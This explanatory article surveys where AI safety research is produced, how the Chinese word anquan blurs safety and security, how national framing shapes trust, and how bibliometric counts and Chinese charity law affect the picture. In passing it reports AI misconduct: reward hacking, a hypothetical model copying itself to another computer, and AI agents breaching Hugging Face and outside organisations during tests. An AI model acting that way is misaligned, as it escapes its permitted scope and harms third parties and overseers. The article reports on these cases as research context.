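# Where AI safety research is done, and how nationality affects trust in it

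## What counts as AI safety research, and what national framing is

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems. The harm may come from a model that fails at its task, from people who use a model for crime, or from what researchers call loss of control, when a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Universities, AI companies and government institutes in a few countries publish most of this work. Since about 2023, governments have treated it as a matter of national interest as well as science, and some readers now believe or dismiss a safety finding because of the country it comes from.

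No authority has settled the boundaries of AI safety research, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write its own definition when it set out to count safety papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that its analysts tested the definition by labelling research articles by hand, revised it over several rounds, and then trained a classifier on the labels. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition "very broad", admits that the classifier sometimes picks up the wrong articles, and treats the totals as estimates.

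Many people in the field use a much narrower definition, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Catastrophic Conception. Under this definition, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this usage to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. After their work, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking (a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its objective) and robustness to conditions unlike those in training.

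Three papers, the first two invented, show how much depends on the choice of definition. In the first, on fairness, a team measures whether a hiring model rejects women more often than equally qualified men. In the second, on robustness, a team builds inputs designed to make an image classifier fail and trains the classifier to handle them, a method called adversarial training. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote the third, on loss of control, in 2021. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports its argument that an AI system able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that without countermeasures the result would be catastrophic.

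A broad definition of AI safety research includes all three papers, while a narrow one includes Gao's and excludes the hiring study. Whether the robustness paper fits the narrow definition depends on its purpose. It probably does if the work is meant to stop attackers from extracting weapons instructions from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and probably does not if it is meant to make a warehouse camera more dependable.

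The *International AI Safety Report*, on which a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises, included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in its first edition in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. The hiring study would have fitted the first edition but not the second, though the narrower scope does not imply that biased hiring is harmless. A country whose researchers work mostly on fairness can therefore rank high or low in AI safety research depending on which scope is used.

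### Four meanings of "where"

A paper's country of origin is also ambiguous. It can mean the country of the authors' affiliation, the authors' nationality, the country of the funder, or the country of the model they studied. Suppose an Indian citizen on the staff of the University of Toronto uses a British government grant to test how easily users can talk a Chinese model out of its refusals. The resulting paper is Canadian by affiliation, Indian by nationality, British by funding, and Chinese by the model studied.

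A researcher's affiliation shows which countries have the institutions and the jobs. Funding shows whose priorities the work may serve, and the country of the model studied shows which developer the finding concerns. A researcher's nationality reveals the least about the work, and readers often guess it from a surname.

Databases mostly assign research to countries by affiliation, because authors print it on their papers and seldom state their citizenship. ETO's Research Almanac does this, and it covers only English-language research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes an edition covering 2019 to 2024. For example, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner born in China, spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, so by affiliation his work counted as Chinese from that year. A 2023 paper on extreme AI risks that he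 co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton counts as both Chinese and Canadian, because Bengio and Hinton hold posts at Canadian universities.

### Anquan

The word "safety" is a further difficulty for readers who follow Chinese work in translation. Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which engineers writing in English keep apart. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a rule for telling them apart: safety concerns whether a system harms its surroundings, and security concerns whether threats in the surroundings harm the system. A car that misjudges distances in fog has a safety problem, while one that accepts a forged software update has a security problem, even though the update may well cause a crash. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to write *anbao* (安保) for security and keep *anquan*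 for safety. He would not change the official names of laws and standards, so translators will still have to choose between "safety" and "security".

A translator's choice between "security" and "safety" affects whether readers expect a Chinese AI standard to contain rules against hackers or against malfunctioning models. In April 2025 two Chinese agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, issued a national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its own English title begins "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote "Basic Safety Requirements" instead, because they judged that the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

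*Anquan* covers concerns ranging from censorship to loss of control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values" top the list of 31 risks in the standard's appendix. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) finds the same priority across the related standards, with Chinese leaders worried about models producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. But the standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in which TC260, the committee responsible for national cybersecurity standards, also asks companies to watch for AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for AI that helps people write malware or make biological weapons.

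The translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) preferred "security" for most of the text. The newsletter that published ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* used "safety/security", and Sheehan does the same wherever the context leaves the meaning open. The slash is clumsy, but it shows readers that the original term could have either meaning.

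Context can sometimes settle whether "safety" or "security" is meant. In July 2024 the Party leadership called, in the official English version, for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". With "security" instead, the clause would read like a plan to guard AI systems against spies. The clause appears in a passage on public emergencies, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, not political content. But it also directly follows a clause on cybersecurity, so the "security" reading remains possible, and Sheehan does not claim to know which AI risks the Party had in mind.

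### What stands next to "safety" in three sets of policy texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026), Guo and Zhang tried to measure such differences instead of arguing from single passages. They collected official policy texts that the European Union, the United States and China issued from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then moved a fifteen-word window through each collection and recorded which terms appeared in it together, counting fixed phrases such as "high risk" as one word.

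To find the terms with a special tie to "safety" or *anquan*, and not merely the common ones, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

In this formula, p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the two terms always occur together and 0 if they occur together only as often as expected by chance.

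| Policy texts | Terms with the highest scores | Windows containing the top term |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) | 975 |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) | 15 |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the name "AI safety". The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the US treats it as a system that should work reliably, and China treats it as infrastructure whose output must not disturb social order. If they are right, a joint statement on "AI safety" may commit its signatories to very little in common.

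The scores may be unreliable, especially the American ones, because some seem to rest on very few mentions of a term. If the window moves one word at a time, a single mention falls into fifteen windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in fifteen windows in the American texts, so each word seems to have been mentioned only once. By the same calculation, "stability" would appear about nine times in the Chinese texts, and "health" about 65 times in the European texts.

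Readers also can't compare scores between countries. The Chinese term for rights and interests appears with *anquan* in all 75 of its windows but scores only 0.225, because *anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that almost any word will often appear near it. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record what governments intend, not what officials enforce, and that their study covers only three powers over three years.

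The European finding is therefore fairly solid, but the American one is weak. The Chinese texts link *anquan* with stability, but Guo and Zhang overstate the link when they call *anquan* "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". The July 2024 clause is a counterexample if Sheehan reads it correctly. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is another, since Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that its 2025 version covers loss of human control.

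### National framing

National framing means presenting or judging a claim about AI in terms of the country it comes from or would benefit. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai reports that a frontier model copied itself to another computer during a test. A newspaper may run the headline "Chinese lab claims AI can escape". A commentator may say that the report will frighten American regulators and so help Chinese companies. A minister may say that, whatever the test found, their country cannot slow down because its rival in the AI race will not.

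The label and the claim about who gains can lead the minister to doubt the finding. With the claim about a race, the minister can accept the finding in full and still refuse to act on it. This claim resembles what political scientists call securitisation, which Guo and Zhang describe as successfully presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Officials in more than one country reason this way. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

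A national frame can also be accurate, since countries do compete over AI and a company's home government can put pressure on it. The reader's reason for discounting a claim is what matters for trust. Discounting is evidence-based if the reason is a fact about the source (its record, its incentives, or its reliance on evidence that outsiders can't check), and nationality-based if the reason is the country alone. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same claim coming from a different country, with everything else unchanged, because a doubt based on evidence would remain.

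In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies pledged to test their models for what the English version of the pledge called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed. He noted that ten of the companies had contributed to the 2025 standard that puts "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks, and that no company can legally launch a model in China without passing the internet regulator's review. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised government policy, while the third named some but also praised the policy.

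One question to three models can illustrate a problem but is too small a test to measure it. Still, Colville's doubts are based on evidence, and they would apply equally to a French company that had helped write censorship rules. The doubts are about what the companies meant by *anquan* and how their models handle politics, so they are no reason to distrust a Chinese team's figures on how often a model gives out weapons instructions, if other researchers can repeat the test.

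Arguments about incentives more easily become arguments about nationality. China signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Sheehan warned against reading much into the signature because the declaration imposed no new requirements and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. The point about requirements applies to every other signatory, so a writer who raises it only against China is no longer discounting the signature on the basis of evidence.

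A source's country can be a reasonable first guide to how much to trust it when a reader knows nothing else about it, because laws and pressures differ between countries. But a reader who doubts a claim because of such a law should be able to name the law and explain how it would distort the claim, and the doubt then no longer rests on nationality alone.

### Events from 2023 to 2026

The summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the declaration along with 28 other parties, including the United States and the EU. During the summit, the British government announced its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests frontier models. The United States founded its own institute the same year. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to national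 security and crime. Zhao remarks that the name change is hard to express in Chinese.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. The release shook financial markets and prompted people worldwide to reassess how competitive Chinese models were, and within weeks the company's chief executive had met President Xi Jinping (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit that February and presented it as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

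The incidents of summer 2026 involved American systems. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported the break-in in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

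## Four counts of where AI safety research is done

Counts of AI safety research consistently put the United States first, but they differ on how far behind China is. American institutions lead Chinese ones by less than two to one among English-language articles under a broad definition of AI safety, and by more than six to one among papers on AI bias. A 2025 list of organisations that do technical safety research includes only one group from China. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes and where its makers looked.

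### English-language articles, 2019 to 2024

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac. Its classifier labelled about 56,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 as safety research, an estimate based on the American count and share. According to the Almanac's *Documentation*, an article counts once for each country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution.

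ETO counts an article if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This definition includes robustness, bias, alignment with human intentions, and explainability (methods for showing why a system produced a given output). It excludes most public-policy research and most work on protecting privacy in machine learning.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share of the country's articles |
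|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 230 | 19.4% |

The last column shows the percentage of each country's articles that are highly cited. ETO calls an article highly cited if it is among the most-cited 10% of its year, so the average for the whole collection is 10%. The percentages for the United States and China are almost the same.

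American articles, however, have more citations on average, at 48.1 each compared with 35.5 for Chinese articles. Older articles have had longer to collect citations, and Chinese articles tend to be newer because China's output grew so fast. Comparing articles only with others from the same year removes most of that disadvantage. Indian articles average 13 citations. Most of them are also recent, since India's output in 2024 was nearly sixteen times that of 2019, but even among articles from the same year, they reach the top tenth less than half as often as the average article.

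The near-tie between the United States and China calls for some caution because a highly cited paper with authors in both countries raises both scores. The Almanac also leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. Including these articles would raise China's article count and might lower its citation rate, since Chinese researchers who publish in English are probably writing for international readers.

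The United States and China were also closer in 2024 than their six-year totals suggest. If output in each country grew at a steady yearly rate, American institutions published about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese institutions went from about 460 to 2,100. On the same assumption, India published about 1,000 in 2024, well ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom. These are rough estimates from the totals and growth rates, but they suggest that a ranking for 2024 alone would differ from the table.

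The classifier makes many mistakes on individual articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its article database reports that other researchers independently relabelled 256 of the 2,806 hand-labelled articles, and that the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. When the Observatory tested the classifier, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research were safety research, and it found 79.8% of all the safety research articles in the test. The errors partly cancel out in the total, because for every 100 articles marked, about 27 do not belong and about 18 others are missing.

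Nobody has shown that these errors fall evenly across countries. Most of the rules used to train the classifier were based on keywords, text patterns or dates. If researchers in one country describe the same kind of work in different words, the classifier may miss more of their work.

China's 12% is low compared with its share of all AI research. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts mainland China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Hung divides the credit for joint papers between countries and uses only papers with a known affiliation. But the news site Semafor found a similar pattern in ETO's own data, reporting that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers.

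### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published three editions of this count, starting with *The state of global AI safety research*. The American share it reported fell by almost half between the first edition and the third.

| Years covered | All articles | US share | US articles | China's share | US share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
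| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 30% |

At least part of the latest fall came from a change in the data. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so an edition that drops 2018 and adds 2024 should contain more American articles than the previous one, but it contains about 1,700 fewer. ETO must have removed or reassigned articles that it had counted as American.

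The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes that could have this effect. ETO stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, and lost about 7% of its publications. A 7% loss would cut about 950 articles from the American total. ETO also began matching authors to institutions with its own software, and warned that correcting affiliations had lowered some publication counts.

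Dropping Web of Science should have had little effect on national shares, since ETO found that the loss was fairly uniform across regions. Correcting the affiliations could have changed the shares, and ETO confirms that the 2019–2024 edition uses the corrected data. But ETO does not say how many articles each country gained or lost, so nobody outside ETO can work out how much of the nine-point fall came from the correction.

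Missing affiliations lower every country's share, because ETO counts an article in the worldwide total even when it cannot tell where the authors work. The ten leading countries together account for at most 56% of the articles. No other country has more than Japan, which is tenth with 931, so it would take at least about 26 more countries to account for the rest. A large part of the remainder therefore probably has no country attached. Hung reports the same weakness in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, where only about 51% of AI publications have affiliation data. Among safety articles whose country is known, the American share must be well above 21%.

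Missing data may also explain much of the earlier fall, from 40% to 30%. China's share did not change and Europe's fell only from 19% to 18%, so the ten points went either to other countries or to articles without a known country. The second edition counted 15,000 more articles than the first, and if the figures are right, American institutions supplied only about 1,500 of them. Such a sudden collapse is hard to believe. ETO warns that its sources take time to add publications and their details, so the newest years are the least complete.

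China has nevertheless been catching up. Within the latest edition, which applies one method to all six years, Chinese output grew more than five times as fast as American output. The ratio of American to Chinese articles is also more reliable than the American share alone, because missing affiliations reduce both countries' totals. It fell from about 3.3 to 2.5 and then 1.7. Even the ratio would mislead if ETO's corrections removed more American articles than Chinese ones, but the growth rates make it unlikely that the whole trend is an error. The fall to 21% still greatly exaggerates any American decline.

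### Staff at safety organisations

China's share is far smaller in a count of people than in a count of articles. A headcount from September 2025 lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, with an estimated 645 full-time-equivalent staff (two half-time researchers count as one). Without organisations that had closed, the figure is 620. The only Chinese entry is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people, or about 1.6% of the total. China's share of ETO's articles is more than seven times as large.

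China has a larger share of a companion list of 489 people who work on policy, governance and advocacy. That list includes 10 people at the China AI Safety and Development Association, 8 at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety in China, and 5 at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Together they make up 4.7% of the list.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the headcount includes only people employed at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations, and so misses much of the academic field. He added that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including a Beijing group with "AI safety and superalignment" in its name. He also wrote that his own centre had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed.

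The compiler accepted that the figure was a proxy. He had searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from the organisations' websites. Such a search probably favours groups with good English-language pages. It also led to overcounting. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also gives 25 people for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in a count focused on the risks of advanced AI.

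Adding a few missing groups would change China's position. China would need about 87 people to make up 12% of the technical list. That is 77 more than the list includes, or about eight groups the size of Yang's. The headcount is therefore weak evidence that China has few safety researchers, and better evidence that few Chinese researchers belong to the network of specialised organisations that grew up around AI safety in the United States and Britain.

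### Papers at three machine-learning conferences

Most authors of recent safety papers have no visible connection to that network, according to a 2026 classification of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The classification used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to categorize all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 from their titles and abstracts. One category covered safety problems in frontier models and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Fairness, reliability and explainability were classified separately, so this definition of safety is much narrower than ETO's.

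The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. There were 9 in 2019 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Another 457 were about training models to follow human intentions. Only 55 tested for dangerous capabilities, and 9 dealt with AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users.

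The makers then searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one (about 16%). They estimate that they missed around a tenth of the organisational affiliations, far too few to change the result. A headcount that starts from a list of known safety organisations will probably miss most of the people who wrote the other 804 papers.

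The published results cover the years, topics, organisations and funders of those 804 papers but not their countries, so the number from China is unknown. Concordia AI keeps a dataset of Chinese papers on frontier safety, but a dataset from one country cannot give that country's share of the world total. The conference data therefore support the general objection to the headcount, but do not show that Chinese researchers account for the gap.

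The classification of conference papers also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. A group that publishes mainly in those places will look inactive, and specialised safety organisations may be more likely than university laboratories to publish this way.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the most often credited philanthropic funder in these papers. Authors credit it in 120 of them, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers whose text the makers could retrieve. Its money is important to the specialised organisations, but most conference papers on safety do not mention it. This count also gives little information about countries where researchers depend on state grants.

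Open Philanthropy is also linked to the first count. Semafor noted that it had given more than $100 million to CSET, which includes ETO. A funder that wants more safety research might welcome ETO's finding that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one country's total to another's. ETO also publishes its definition and the classifier's error rates, so readers can judge the method.

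### How the ranking changes within research on bias

ETO includes research on bias, but the conference classification does not. This affects who is counted, because most researchers who study bias do not study catastrophic risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 83.1% homophily between the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics, meaning that most links in the network stay within one field. A few authors account for most of the links between the two fields.

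In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined the bias literature by country. They selected 692 papers, nearly all published since 2015, from several large databases and the proceedings of a fairness conference, and sorted them by hand into five subfields. American institutions contributed to 389 of the papers, British ones to 79 and Chinese ones to 60. The first author worked in the United States in 48.7% of the papers.

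The country with the second-most papers varies by subfield. In general fairness, which supplies definitions and methods to the other subfields, American first authors wrote 58.3% of the papers, followed by British first authors with 8.8% and German first authors with 7.2%. Chinese first authors wrote 1.3%, about 4 of 319 papers. In work on bias in language models, China was second with 17.2%, about 26 of 151 papers. China was also second in recommender systems, software that suggests products or videos, and Canada was second in health.

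About half of the bias papers with a Chinese first author are therefore about language models. How much Chinese researchers appear to study bias depends on which papers are counted. They wrote few of the general fairness papers, but more of the language model papers than researchers from any other country except the United States. Shrestha and colleagues interpret this as a Chinese preference for technologies already in use over basic fairness theory. That is plausible, but they have data only on what researchers published, not on why.

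The bias study's citation results seem to contradict ETO's. China has one of the two lowest median citation counts among the leading countries in the bias study, whereas ETO finds Chinese articles in the top tenth almost as often as American ones. The mix of subfields may explain some of the difference, because the bias study compares countries without adjusting for a paper's age or subfield. China has many papers on language models, which have a median of 6 citations in this collection, and very few on general fairness, which have a median of 13.

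The selection of papers may also favour the United States. The databases mainly index English-language journals and conferences, and one of the search strings required the words "decision-making" as well as "bias", which suits some research traditions better than others. Shrestha and colleagues accept that gaps in the databases explain part of the imbalance, but expect that wider coverage would reduce it without reversing it. A reversal does seem unlikely, since the American lead over China is more than six to one. The exact ratio is much less certain, as is the near-absence of countries whose researchers publish in other languages.

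### Cities

None of the four counts breaks research down by city, but the names of the organisations allow some estimates. The San Francisco Bay Area and London stand out in the 2025 headcount. Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Constellation, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research, all headquartered in the Bay Area, have 173 of the 620 active technical staff, or 28%. In London, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the London Initiative for AI Safety have 109, or 18%. Both figures leave out smaller organisations and count staff who work in other cities as if they worked at headquarters.

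Counting articles gives a different geographic distribution. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most safety articles in ETO's data, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The academy is based in Beijing but runs institutes in many Chinese cities, so not all of its articles come from Beijing. Stanford and Berkeley, both in the Bay Area, published 445 and 412.

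Tsinghua has the most highly cited articles in the world, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. About a quarter of Tsinghua's safety articles are in the top tenth of their year, a higher rate than Stanford's or Berkeley's. Measured by published work, Beijing is therefore a major centre of safety research, although it barely appears in the technical headcount.

No institution from London or Shanghai is among ETO's ten most productive organisations. Ranking single institutions favours cities where one university dominates, and a city can publish a great deal without a place in the top ten if its research is divided among several universities, companies and public laboratories. London's place in the headcount also depends heavily on a government institute and a company laboratory, and much of the work of such bodies may never be published in a journal.

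### Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers

Researchers in the two leading countries, the United States and China, write some safety papers together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year for which they considered the data complete. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

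International collaboration also varies by subfield. In the bias study, American researchers wrote 29 papers with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese colleagues. China's fourth place is consistent with its small role in general fairness research, which makes up nearly half of the papers in that study.

A country can work with its largest partner less than the two countries' size would suggest. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. A raw count of joint papers favours big producers, so they estimated how many papers each pair of countries would write together if partners were matched at random, keeping each country's number of partners and total number of collaborations the same on average. They then measured how far the real count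 was above or below this estimate.

An example from 2021 shows why the adjustment is useful. France wrote 198 joint papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Collaboration with France was therefore more important to Tunisian research than to Italian research.

By this measure, the United States and China have collaborated less than expected since 2000, and the shortfall has widened even as they have published more joint papers. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. Gallo and colleagues describe the two countries as "holding back", though their method cannot separate political pressure from distance, language or differing research interests.

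Their data cover AI research in general, and safety research may differ. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its cross-border research data describes a public dataset of joint safety papers by country pair and year, which would allow the same test. The dataset leaves out any year in which a pair published fewer than 25 papers together, because errors in affiliations could easily distort such small numbers. That rule is reasonable for the United States and China, but it excludes most collaboration between smaller countries.

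## Who pays for safety research in China

China has a much larger share of published articles on AI safety than of the staff at specialised safety organisations. Philanthropy may explain part of that gap. Private donors in the United States and Britain support non-profits that work only on AI safety, while most Chinese safety researchers work in universities and state-backed laboratories. In October 2026, Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that safety work in China lacks money more than it lacks people who worry about AI.

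### Private money in the United States and Britain

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* points out that foundations pay for much of the deeper safety research in the West, so it does not have to make a profit. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a leading example. A foundation that spends a private fortune can support a research group years before any company or government wants the results. When Corvino became interested in AI safety in 2019, ideas that are now fairly mainstream still sounded like science fiction. He thinks this distance from politics left researchers free to pursue strange or unpopular questions.

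Public money for outside researchers came later. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers grants of up to £1 million and free computing time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. The range is wide and comes from one writer, so it indicates only the rough scale. He predicts well over $1 billion by 2027, but that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public and their newly rich shareholders giving some of the money away.

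### The two laws of 2016

China's charitable sector grew quickly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, but corruption scandals soon damaged public trust in it. The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clear legal status and tax incentives, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. According to Corvino, the government wanted private money for schools, health care and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become an independent political force.

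Corvino cites Article 4 of the law, which puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates that wording to a 2023 amendment. If so, the law has become more explicit about Party control since it was passed.

The Charity Law allows donors to support science, which received about a tenth of Chinese donations in 2023. It affects AI safety less directly, by giving donors good reason to choose causes that officials already approve of. Health and education together received 62% of the money.

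The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, restricts money from abroad. Suppose a foundation in California wants to pay three researchers in Beijing to study whether AI models deceive their users. It must either register an office in China, under a system that the public-security authorities oversee, or find a Chinese partner and file the project as a temporary activity. In the second case, according to EconoTimes, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, with separate accounts for the project.

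Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but came to get 80–90% of it from within China in the years after the law. His finding concerns non-profits in general. Hardly any Chinese group worked on AI safety in 2016, so in this field the law mostly blocked future foreign funding.

Corvino suspects that the Overseas NGO Law matters more for AI safety than the Charity Law. He doubts Beijing would let foreign money reach Chinese organisations on a large scale even if it fully accepted the case for acting on AI risk. Coefficient Giving was recruiting grant-makers with a China background in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, but the Overseas NGO Law limits what those grant-makers could pay for inside the country.

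### How much Chinese donors give

Corvino compares charitable giving in the two countries in 2023, along with Forbes' counts of billionaires.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Donations in 2023 | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Billionaires' combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

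American donors gave about 27 times as much as Chinese donors, although American billionaires are only about four times as rich as Chinese ones. The gap is wider for individual donors, with Americans giving about $373 billion and Chinese about $4.6 billion, a ratio of about 80 to one. The gap in individual giving probably matters more for independent research than the gap in total giving, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill has little reason to fund a cause they have not endorsed.

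The absence of donors who choose AI safety explains more of the funding gap than China's low total giving does. Corvino's estimate for Western AI safety philanthropy equals between 0.04% and 0.11% of all American giving. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their $21 billion, AI safety would receive between $9 million and $23 million a year. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per post, that would support between 90 and 230 people, while the two 2025 lists of safety staff included 33 people in China. Corvino also notes that a single billionaire could provide the money.

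Nobody has published a figure for what independent safety groups in China receive. In Corvino's judgement, they have "basically no money". The Chinese donation data come from *Giving China 2024*, a report co-written by a Tsinghua University institute, but EconoTimes observes that the report does not separate AI safety from other scientific research. Chinese experts have seen funding as a problem since at least spring 2024, when Concordia AI reported that they were discussing minimum levels of funding for safety research.

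### Careers and research questions

The shortage of donors affects careers first. In San Francisco, Washington or London, a graduate who worries about AI can find a well-paid job at an AI safety organisation. Corvino writes that the options in China are an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of posts, and that families and peers still expect a "real" job eventually. While living in Beijing, he met many talented people who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. He offers no survey, so his account doesn't show how many such people there are.

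The largest employers of safety researchers in China also do other work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains its own models, and CAICT is a large think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme but also develops the InternLM family of models. Safety teams there have to compete with other projects for money and computing power.

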